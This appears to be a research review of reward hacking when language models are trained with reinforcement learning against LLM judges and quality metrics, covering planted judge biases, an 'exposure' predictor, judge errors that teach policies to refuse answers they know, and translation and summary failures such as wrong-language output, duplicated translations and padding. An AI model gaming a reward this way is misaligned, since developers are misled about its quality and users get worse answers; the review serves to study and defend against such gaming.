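
Wang and colleagues built a test environment called CHERRL, in which two judges based on the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, read every output. One is a clean judge, which scores the output against a rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The other looks only for one feature that the researchers have chosen, such as a stock phrase. The reward is

$$R = \text{clean score} + \alpha b$$

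where b is 1 if the output has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α sets the size of the bonus (0.5 in the main experiments). The policy learns from the sum, but the researchers record the two parts separately. They can therefore see whether a rising reward comes from better answers or from the bonus.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained with GRPO on either VerInstruct, a collection of instructions with constraints, or HealthBench, a collection of health questions. The four planted features were particular words or phrases, a warm closing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. Pairing each feature with each collection gave eight settings.

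Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature appeared in a substantial share of the top-scoring outputs. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. By this measure, the policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings.

| Prompts and planted feature | Start of hacking (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
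|---|---|---|---|
| Health, warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health, particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer. A ratio of 1 means no association. If 10% of good answers and 17% of the others praise themselves, the ratio is (0.10 / 0.90) / (0.17 / 0.83), or about 0.54.

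Hacking generally started sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, so the feature becomes more common even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so ordinary learning tended to make it less common.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and some features may also have been more common than others at the start. The two settings without hacking were warm closings in answers to instructions and the three-part format in health advice. Wang and colleagues attribute both results to the rarity of these features and expect that longer training would have led to hacking there too.

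A smaller bonus delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. When the bonus was for particular words in health advice, hacking started at step 133 with an α of 0.3 and at step 70 with an α of 1.0. When it was for the three-part format, hacking started at step 316 with the smaller α and at step 262 with the larger. The size of the bonus may have mattered so little because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in a group, which enlarges a small bonus when the outputs otherwise score alike.

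Once hacking had started, most features spread through the outputs within about 100 steps, but the three-part format took about 140 steps to go from 20% of outputs to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. It was also the hardest feature to produce. When the researchers simply asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

Hacking also lowered scores on separate tests. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training with the clean judge alone, and between 23.7 and 27.3 after training with a biased reward. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4, and between 36.1 and 44.4. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both tests, although it took the longest to appear.

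The clean judge is also a language model with its own biases. Two of the researchers scored outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is small enough for the judge to detect a bonus of 0.5, but a small check by members of the team can't rule out subtler biases.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a language-model agent could tell from the training logs when hacking began. The agent could see the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate clean score. Its estimate fell within the threshold range in four of the six runs and missed by five or six steps in the other two. The agent cost about five cents per run. All six runs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

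### How often the policy writes what the judge wrongly accepts

A planted bonus shows how hacking develops, but real judges have their own flaws. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which of these flaws a policy would exploit first. They used the 14 kinds of answer with no content from their tests on fixed outputs, such as a single bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

The policy can learn such a pattern only if it writes the pattern and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

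$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of outputs per training step (256 in their runs), p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts the pattern as correct. Exposure is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern at the start of training.

In one run, for example, 2.13% of the policy's outputs claimed special authority for an answer, and the judge accepted 61% of such claims. That gives an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.33. The judge accepted a second pattern, an empty promise to prove the answer, 90% of the time, but only 0.59% of outputs contained one, so its exposure was about 1.35. The policy exploited the claims of authority first.

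On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of the 14 patterns in only 19 of its 174,760 answers to mathematics problems. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the total exposure would have been below 0.03. To make the patterns more common, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with answers that matched the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and all 14 together made up about a quarter. The researchers rotated these shares between three starting policies, so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how often judges accepted it.

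They then ran GRPO for 300 steps per run, with seven judges and 36 main runs. They counted exploitation as having begun when the rate of wrong answers that showed a pattern and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. Exploitation began in 12 of the main runs. The three runs that started from an unseeded policy had no exploitation.

In six further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. They chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher exposure and the other had either the higher false-positive rate or the higher frequency. For each measure, the table shows how often the policy exploited the highest-ranked pattern first.

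| Measure taken before training | Main runs (12) | Two-pattern runs (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 6 | 2 |
| Frequency in the policy's outputs | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first pattern exploited did not rank highest on either of the two separate measures. Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. Doubling it roughly halved the number of steps beforehand. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

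These results help explain why Huang and colleagues found a more accurate judge easier to exploit than the model it came from. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against both. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in only one, the only run where the original model's highest exposure exceeded 1.92.

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy adopts first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the policy later switched to the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often, although that pattern's exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. The switch happens because GRPO compares each output's score with its group's average. Once most outputs in a group show the first pattern, that average approaches the judge's acceptance rate for the pattern, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can score above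 it.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues also sorted the problems by difficulty. The untrained policy had answered the hard problems correctly once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy ones five to seven times. They compared twelve pairs of runs, where the two runs in each pair differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problems. The policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy ones in none.

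The advantage formula explains much of this. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight outputs in a group. An accepted output scores 1, which is 1 − q above the group's average. The software in this study calculates the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted output is therefore

$$A = \frac{1 - q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

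Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of outputs on hard problems, which gave an accepted output an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, which gave an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted trick therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem. If the advantage were not divided by the standard deviation, the ratio would still be a little over 2.

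Training also makes a pattern less likely each time the judge rejects it. On average, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other outputs. A pattern accepted 61% of the time scores well above average in groups where the average acceptance rate is 21%, but slightly below average where it is 64%. The policy is therefore less likely to learn a trick on easy problems, where honest attempts usually earn the reward too. Lyu and colleagues found that a score that included this difference in acceptance rates separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure did.

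The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole result.

### Blocking one pattern with a rule

Lyu and colleagues ran four more experiments that come close to testing a pre-filter. Each repeated an earlier run on hard problems but added a rule that rejected every output showing one chosen pattern, and the judge scored the rest. In all four runs, the policy exploited a pattern that the rule didn't cover.

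In two of the runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The policy had been exploiting a different pattern, so the rule did not change which one it exploited first. A developer who tests a judge on fixed outputs and blocks its worst flaw could likewise miss the flaw that the policy exploits.

In the other two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, but the policy then exploited another pattern. Exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

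The researchers had recorded their predictions before training. Predictions based on exposure identified the first pattern correctly in three of the four runs, while those based on the false-positive rate were wrong in all four. In the run where exposure gave the wrong prediction, the judge accepted 30% of outputs with the predicted pattern, barely more than the 26% it accepted across all the policy's outputs, so the pattern gained little from the judge's rewards.

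The short delays probably understate what a filter can do, because fine-tuning had supplied the policy with 13 other patterns to fall back on. The timing formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their main runs gives an idea of how much this matters:

$$t \approx 281 \times \text{exposure}^{-1.03}$$

If a rule blocks a pattern with an exposure of 4 and the next pattern has an exposure of 2, exploitation is expected to start at about step 140 instead of about step 70. If the next pattern has an exposure of only 0.2, the expected start is about step 1,500. That last figure is far outside the data, since the runs lasted 300 steps, but it illustrates that a filter's value depends on the next flaw as much as on the one it blocks.

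One trick can also replace another when no flaw was planted. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that filters and a length-based reward stopped some simple tricks against a 3-billion-parameter judge but introduced others.

### Verdicts on single answers and on kinds of question

A policy that discovers a contentless answer the judge wrongly accepts can use it on almost any problem, but many of a judge's mistakes concern only one answer to one question. Yue and Vance used 814 training runs, with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the policies, to study which mistakes spread to new questions.

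The policies had to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Most of the judges saw no reference answer and estimated the probability that the policy's answer was correct. At a threshold of 0.5, judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore also tested higher thresholds. They set the strictest one so that the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

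The effect of wrongly accepted answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. The difference was only three points on new questions, about 9% as large. This fits the earlier result in which models memorised an arbitrary rule's mistakes question by question.

When the judge's wrong rejections fell on one kind of question, their effect spread to other questions of that kind. Of the 750 training questions in one set, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. Llama answered 12 of these correctly before training, and the strict judge, based on Qwen3.5-9B, rejected 11 of those 12 answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it had known, but for only 1%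 of present-day capitals.

The judge rated these answers as likely to be correct. It gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict threshold was about 0.98. When the researchers prevented the trained policy from saying "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers. The table shows the share of known capitals of former states that each policy then refused to give on new questions.

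| Rejected, out of 12 | Llama refuses, % | Qwen refuses, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 97 | 76 |

Four rejections among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. With no rejections, it still refused 31% of them, probably because the list was strict on other questions. With a more lenient list, rejecting all 12 answers instead of none raised refusals in the category from 5% to 90%, although Llama refused only 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions.

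Average scores would not have revealed the problem, because the judges changed which questions the policies refused but left the total about the same. Across all new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections.

### Juries, reference answers and length

A majority vote of five judges gave nearly the same result. At the same strictness, the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the policies trained with it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. The judges came from different companies, but when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A vote corrects mistakes that judges make independently, so it does little about mistakes that most of them share. A more lenient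 vote would have rejected only two to four of the 12 answers, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with it.

A reference answer did help, but how much depended on the judge's threshold. When the Qwen3.5-9B judge could see the correct answer and used its ordinary threshold, the policies refused none of the questions about known former-state capitals. When the researchers made the same judge accept only 35% of answers, it had to reject many that matched the reference, and Llama refused about 73% of those questions.

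Scoring rules that use no judge can also teach a policy to refuse. For one collection of questions, the answer key accepted only a few exact wordings and rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers. Both these rejections and the refusals occurred across all kinds of question. Llama refused 70% of new questions, and Qwen refused all of them in four of six runs.

A grader's preference for a certain form of answer spread to new questions much more than a wrong verdict on a single fact did. One grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, which made the models write longer answers in all eight runs. About 67% of this grader's effect on training questions carried over to new ones. Length spreads easily because lengthening an answer requires no knowledge of the subject.

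The spread of a form of answer from judge to model can also be useful. Training with one judge led Llama to answer in full sentences, and its answers became about twice as long. On one collection, training corrected about a third of the answers that had been wrong. Yue and Vance attribute this to the form of the answers, because so little of the judge's knowledge of single facts spread to Llama.

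### Relevance to summaries and translations

None of these experiments trained a policy to summarise or translate. Some used mathematics problems and factual questions, which have definite answers. CHERRL used instructions and health questions, which allow replies long enough to include a warm closing or a line of self-praise. Such additions would be conspicuous in a one-sentence summary or a translation. The exact features and step numbers therefore don't carry over to those tasks, but some of the mechanisms should, because they follow from GRPO or from how language models generalise.

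A policy should find flaws like copying and length early. Wang and colleagues found that hacking started sooner when the feature was correlated with good answers. In a news summary, a sentence copied from the top of the article is usually accurate and covers the main facts, and a longer summary has room for more details. Both features probably have odds ratios above 1, so ordinary learning could make them more common before any hacking begins. This is a good reason to filter for them from the first step, as *Translate-R1* does.

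The low natural rates of flawed answers in the mathematics experiment may be a poor guide to summarization and translation. A small model rarely answers a mathematics problem with a lone bracket, but it may often copy a sentence or slip into the wrong language. If 2% of summaries were near-copies and a judge wrongly accepted half of them, their exposure would be 256 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2.56 without seeding. In *Mending the Holes*, training amplified similar flaws in a translation scorer without planted examples, although the scorer was a quality estimation model rather than a prompted judge.

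Developers could measure exposure before training a summariser. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 outputs from each starting policy for each set of problems, about 5% of what one training run produces. A developer could count the near-copies, overlong summaries and wrong-language outputs in such a sample and check how the judge scores them. If the scores are graded, the developer would compare the average score of the faulty outputs with that of other outputs for the same prompt. This method covers only flaws the developer has thought to look for.

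The result for hard prompts suggests that low-resource languages are the most vulnerable. Before training, the policy in *Translate-R1* earned only 3.4% of the maximum reward for summaries in these languages, so many groups probably contained at most one output with any reward. If the only output rewarded is a bad summary that the judge scored by mistake, it gets the full advantage of 2.65, even if its score is only 0.25. Judges also tend to be less reliable in these languages, so such mistakes should be more common.

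It is harder to say how much a judge's tendency to wrongly reject answers to one kind of question would affect training on summaries and translations. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests, but the judges' wrong rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories, so they didn't train a policy on that task. Their policies could also earn 0.5 by refusing, an option a summariser normally doesn't have.

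The translation tool in *Translate-R1* gives the policy an alternative to answering on its own. If the judge undervalued the policy's own translations into one language, a few training examples might teach the policy to call the tool for every sentence in that language. A filter could have the same effect. If a language check often misidentified a regional variety as a more common related one and rejected good translations, the policy might avoid that variety, and an average over all languages would hardly change. Developers could catch this by counting the filter's rejections separately for each language and kind of text.

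## Failures seen in training translators and summarisers, and the filters added against them

Researchers who train translators and summarisers have reported outputs in the wrong language, missing or invented content, excessive length and copied text. They usually noticed a failure in the outputs and then added a check for it. The most detailed account is *Mending the Holes*, published in March 2026 by a team at Carnegie Mellon University. Its method, WALAR, takes its reward from a quality estimation model rather than a prompted judge, so its figures don't carry over directly to systems like *Translate-R1*. However, prompted judges have also given high scores to accurate text in the wrong language, as they did with Egyptian Arabic.

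### Translations in the wrong language

The Carnegie Mellon team wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations. They trained on 254,000 sentences covering 1,016 language directions, without reference translations. For the reward, they used MetricX-24, which scored each translation against its source sentence from −25 (worst) to 0. The main model they trained was LLaMAX3-8B, which was built to translate between more than 100 languages. They used GRPO to train it, comparing eight translations of each sentence.

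With MetricX as the only reward, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. One English sentence, which the policy should have translated into Chinese, shows how this could happen. MetricX gave −3.70 to a Chinese translation with invented details, −3.59 to a Japanese translation, and −0.66, close to a perfect score, to an English paraphrase.

A much smaller policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to exploit a different flaw by writing its translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and it receives the source, the translation and any reference as one string. The researchers believe it treated the second copy as a matching reference. In preliminary experiments, all of this policy's outputs had this form. The larger policies didn't repeat their translations.

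To stop wrong-language output, the team added GlotLID, a program that can identify more than 1,600 languages. If GlotLID detects the wrong language, the reward is −25, regardless of the MetricX score.

| | Before training | MetricX only | With language check | With language check and word alignment | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language, % | 7.67 | 92.43 | 3.96 | 4.44 | 0 |
| Average length, tokens | 83 | 40 | 79 | 65 | 62 |

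The language check brought the error rate below its starting point. But the team used GlotLID in both the check and the evaluations, so a policy that learned to write text GlotLID misidentifies would also have looked successful.

### Missing and added content

The average output fell to 40 tokens, against 62 in the references. This suggests that the policy left things out, but the change of language may explain part of the drop, because the same sentence can take several times as many tokens in one language as in another. With the language check in place, the outputs averaged 79 tokens, and the researchers found that the policy tended to add content. The untrained policy's outputs were slightly longer still, so training may not have caused all of the excess.

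The second part of WALAR, a word-alignment score, measures how much of the source the translation covers and how much it adds. A multilingual model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The program then compares every source word with every word of the translation, and aligns two words if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. With *a* aligned pairs, *m* words in the source and *n* in the translation, precision is a/n and recall is a/m. Their F1 score simplifies to

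$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2a}{m + n}$$

Suppose a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation in which every word aligns. F1 is 1. If the policy adds five words of invented detail, F1 falls to 20/25, or 0.8. If it instead drops three of the ten words, seven pairs remain and F1 is 14/17, or about 0.82. The combined reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ \text{MetricX} + 20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

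The five invented words therefore carry a penalty of 4 points and the three missing words about 3.5, even if MetricX does not detect them. A major error carries a penalty of 5 under MQM, the rating scheme that MetricX follows.

The researchers trained LLaMAX with different parts of this reward. The table gives average scores for translation from a set of representative languages. spBLEU counts word pieces shared with a human reference. The researchers gave wrong-language outputs the lowest possible score on xCOMET, a metric trained on human ratings.

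| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 18.11 | 70.25 |

Rewarding word alignment raised spBLEU by nearly six points and slightly lowered xCOMET. The researchers trust spBLEU more here because it is a fixed calculation, while training against one neural metric can inflate the scores of others. This is reasonable, but the case for a weight as high as 20 is weaker. On a validation set, spBLEU rose from 12.88 with no word alignment to 18.32 at a weight of 5 and 19.71 at 20, so four-fifths of the gain came by 5, where xCOMET was also at its highest. At 25, spBLEU fell to 16.66 and the other metrics fell too, possibly because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the alignment score.

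Native speakers compared translations from the fully trained policy and the original model without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy's translation to the original model's by 42% to 24% from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and by 51% to 10% from English to Kannada, and rated the rest as equal. The study doesn't give the number of translations they compared. The average score from Gemini 3 Flash, which saw human references, also rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. The human comparison is good evidence that the whole method improves translation, but it can't settle the disagreement between spBLEU and xCOMET because nobody rated the policies trained without word alignment.

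### An earlier rule for language and length

Translation researchers had encountered the same problems two years earlier. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used an older quality estimation model, COMET-QE, as the reward. The policy generated eight translations of each sentence and was trained only on the one with the highest score. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, COMET-QE gave 2.84 to a correct English translation, 4.58 to a German one, and 5.60 to an English one followed by five invented rules for drinking.

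He and colleagues added a rule that excluded any translation in the wrong language or with an unusual length relative to the source. They set the acceptable range separately for each language pair. The rule also covered copied source text, which counts as the wrong language, and repetition, which makes an output too long.

The worst case was a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model trained on low-resource languages. Its score on BLEURT, a metric not used in training, fell from 59.4 to 41.4 without the rule and rose to 65.9 with it. Scores on COMET, which compares the translation with a reference, rose in both runs, so a developer who watched only COMET would have missed the collapse. The same training caused no such collapse in LLaMA-2 7B, and the rule barely changed the result (69.5 with it, 69.6 without).

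Wrong-language and length errors could stay rare until late in training and then surge, so checking the outputs halfway through a run can give false reassurance. He et al. warn that their length rule misses hallucinations of normal length, and that language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text. They applied the language and length rules together, so their results don't separate the effects of the two.

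### Outputs that are too long or too short

Whether a length failure makes outputs too long or too short depends partly on the scorer. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators judged equal in quality. A scorer with no length bias would prefer the shorter version half the time.

| Scorer | Prefers shorter, out of English, % | Prefers shorter, into English, % |
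|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4 | 51.9 |
| CometKiwi | 50.4 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 49.9 | 48.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 40.6 | 42.2 |

Quality estimation models tended to rate the shorter translation higher, and Gemini the longer one. These biases are modest, but training could amplify them. A policy trained with Gemini as the judge would be more likely to pad its translations. One trained with MetricX or CometKiwi would be more likely to cut them, which a maximum length can't prevent.

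Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, measured what happens without a length check, although their policies wrote how-to instructions instead of summaries. The judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, compared the instructions with a reference and looked for any failure serious enough to stop a reader reaching the goal, such as a missing step. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time. The reward was 1 if the judge found no such failure, plus up to 1 for correctly numbered steps and up to 1 for length. With r as the output's length divided by the reference's, the length term was

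$$L(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |r - 1| \le 0.2 \\ e^{-5(|r-1| - 0.2)/0.8} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An output 1.5 times as long as the reference gets a length score of 0.15, and one twice as long gets less than 0.01. Very short outputs lose points in the same way.

| Policy | Passed before training, % | Passed with length term, % | Length ratio | Passed without length term, % | Length ratio |
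|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.29 | 43.52 | 1.01 | 54.41 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.52 | 48.62 | 1.00 | 67.00 | 1.53 |

The policies trained without the length term score much higher, but their extra length is enough to account for the whole difference, so the lower scores may be more accurate. Chang and colleagues also analysed instructions from seven models that had not gone through this training. For a given topic and number of steps, each extra percentage point of length relative to the reference raised the odds of passing by about 1.5%. The 4B policy's outputs were 33 points longer without the length term. Multiplying the odds by 1.015 to the power 33 would raise its pass rate from 43.5% with the term to about 56% without it, slightly above the 54.4% it actually reached. The same calculation gives about 68% for the 8B policy, which actually reached 67%.

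The judge may have been right to pass the longer outputs, because many instructions failed for leaving out a cooking time or a quantity, which a longer version might include. But the task asked for one short sentence per step, and the runs without the length term were only preliminary. The lower scores are also supported by an outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it graded the 4B policy trained with the length term, the pass rate still rose from 15.7% to 24.8%. Chang and colleagues report no such test for the longer outputs.

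A general reward model can fail to account for length even when the prompt sets a limit. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Liang, Li and colleagues) gives an example in which the prompt asked for 66 words. The reward model scored a 688-word answer at 0.37 and a 58-word answer at 0.22, while human raters gave the long answer 1 and the short one 4. A word count would have been enough to reject the long answer.

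### Length and lost information in summarisers

Summarisers have had the same problem with length. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a model with half a billion parameters to summarise several documents at once. The reward didn't use a judge; it measured how well the summary's topics matched those of the documents. In early trials, summaries grew to as much as five times the target length, perhaps because a longer summary can mention more topics.

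The researchers then added a length term, e to the power −|length − target| / target, which is 1 at the target, 0.37 at twice the target and 0.02 at five times the target. Measuring length in tokens controlled it much better than measuring it in sentences, because a policy can meet a sentence target by writing longer sentences. Two of the researchers read 200 summaries from the trained models and found no sign that they were stuffed with topic words.

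Controlling length doesn't guarantee that a summary keeps the right information. In *SumOne*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise long records of an AI agent's work, so that the agent could continue without rereading them. They compared two rewards with the same length penalty. For the first, a judge scored the summary directly. For the second, another model used the summary to restore deleted parts of the record, and a judge compared the result with the original.

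| Training | Web search | Coding | Memory test | Memory test, questions about several sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Judge scores the summary | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Judge scores the restored record | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Training with direct scores made the summaries more useful for search and coding but worse on the memory test, which asks questions about past conversations. The drop was largest for questions that combine several sessions. The training data came only from search and coding, so the change of subject could explain part of the drop. However, the policy trained on restored records had the same data and lost much less. A judge may find a summary complete when it lacks a detail that someone will need later. Trying to use the summary is a stricter test, though it requires a call to another model for each output.

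### Copied and repeated text

A sentence copied from the source into a summary can pass both a language check and a length check, and some scorers favour such copying. Li and colleagues considered an automatic scorer that tests whether each sentence of a summary follows from the source. It sometimes scored human-written summaries lower than machine summaries that closely followed the document's first paragraph. No policy was trained against this scorer, but such training would have created a clear incentive to copy.

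A check on short word sequences would be harder to evade than the exact-match rule that *Translate-R1* seems to use. A 20-word sentence copied from the article contains 17 four-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle breaks four of them, but the other 13 (76%) still match the article. To avoid detection, the policy would have to change one word in every few, which would be closer to paraphrasing.

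In translation, WALAR's word-alignment score fixed one flaw but introduced a new one, as in the runs where a rule blocked one trick and the policy adopted another. A word left in the source language aligns very well with itself, so a policy can raise its score by mixing source words into the translation. GlotLID couldn't reliably detect these mixtures in preliminary experiments, so the researchers added a second program, MaskLID, which finds passages in another language and removes them before the reward is calculated, so that copied words earn no alignment credit.

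Repetition often makes an output unusually long, so a length rule catches much of it. The doubled translations from Qwen2.5-0.5B, for instance, would have been about twice the normal length. A repeated phrase in an output of normal length needs a separate test, such as the repetition ratio that Amazon's researchers used to clean their data for *Translate-R1* but left out of the reward.

### Which checks have been tested by removal

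The best way to test a check is to repeat the training without it and compare the outputs. Few published checks have been tested this way.

| Check | Project | Training run without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Language | *Mending the Holes* | Yes, with no word alignment in either run |
| Word alignment | *Mending the Holes* | Yes |
| Removal of copied source words | *Mending the Holes* | Described from preliminary experiments only |
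| Language and length together | He and colleagues | Yes |
| Length | Chang and colleagues | Yes, in preliminary runs |
| Numbered steps | Chang and colleagues | No |
| Length | Li and colleagues | Early trials only |
| Copied sentences and length | *Translate-R1* | No |

The evidence is strongest for language checks in translation, where removing the check ruined the policy. It is weaker for length checks in summarisation, because the clearest comparison comes from how-to instructions rather than summaries. Both translation projects that tested their checks used quality estimation models as graders, so their results don't show how often a prompted judge would have caught the same errors without those checks.

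He and colleagues came closest to testing a filter against verbatim copying. Their language rule catches source sentences copied into a translation, but they didn't measure copying separately, and a language rule can't detect copying in a summary.

### Gates, multipliers and added terms

Developers can apply the same check as a gate, as a multiplier on the judge's score, or as a term that adds or subtracts points independently of the judge. The choice affects which outputs the policy learns to prefer.

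The table applies the length curve from *How2Everything* in each way, with a judge that gives 1 or 0. The long output is 1.53 times as long as the reference, so its length score is 0.13. The gate rejects any output more than 1.2 times as long as the reference.

| Output | Added term | Multiplier | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right length, judge accepts | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Too long, judge accepts | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
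| Right length, judge rejects | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Too long, judge rejects | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

With the added term, a bad output of the right length earns almost as much reward as a good one that is too long. This can help early in training, when the judge rejects everything, because the policy can at least learn the right length. But it also rewards useless outputs for their length, which the multiplier does not. With the gate, the policy can't learn that an accurate output that is too long is better than a bad one.

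An added term also needs a suitable weight. In *SumOne*, a weight of 0.1 on the length penalty gave the best results. At 0.01 the summaries were needlessly long, and at 0.2 and 0.5 they lost useful information. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had to search for a suitable weight when they added a length penalty to a summariser of Reddit posts. They propose an alternative that avoids the search. Instead of maximising the score r, the policy tries to match the score of an example summary that annotators had preferred:

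$$R = -\left(r_{\text{output}} - r_{\text{example}}\right)^2$$

They treat length the same way, so the policy gains nothing from exceeding the example on either measure. However, a summary better than the example also loses reward.

A gate makes most sense for a failure that leaves the output useless, such as a translation in the wrong language. Length problems vary in severity, so a gradual penalty suits them better.

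### What the checks cost

A copy check can penalise correct copying. Names, product codes and web addresses often stay the same in translation, so a short sentence made up mostly of names may look untranslated. WALAR's removal of source-language passages could also remove credit for a name that belongs in the translation. If all eight translations keep the name, the loss largely cancels out in GRPO, but one that wrongly changes it could gain an advantage. The Carnegie Mellon team reduced this risk for four of its source languages by excluding sentences in which names made up more than 60% of the tokens.

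For summaries, a rule that counts only whole copied sentences does not penalise names and short quotations, but a check for copied word sequences needs a threshold high enough to allow them. The SummEval ratings showed that some copied sentences are good summaries.

Length checks can fail when the source and output are in different languages. The Carnegie Mellon team selected training sentences using length limits based on a collection of the same sentences in 101 languages. The limits were 10 to 50 tokens for English, 20 to 90 for German, 50 to 230 for Hindi and 50 to 250 for Bengali. A rule that rejected any translation with more than twice as many tokens as the source would therefore reject most correct translations from English into Hindi. Developers can avoid this by setting a separate range for each language pair, as He and colleagues did, or by comparing the output with a reference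 in the same language.

Word alignment has a similar limit, because it works only on text that has been split into words. The Carnegie Mellon team left out target languages written without spaces, except Chinese, which it split into words with a separate program.

A policy may also learn to produce outputs that fall just inside a threshold, as could happen with the length rule in *Translate-R1*. This didn't happen in *How2Everything*, where the policies' outputs could run 20% longer than the reference without penalty but averaged between 0.94 and 1.01 times its length. One explanation is that output length varies, so a policy that aimed for the upper limit would often exceed it and incur a steep penalty. The penalty in *Translate-R1* is much gentler, so its policy would have less incentive to stay well within the limit.

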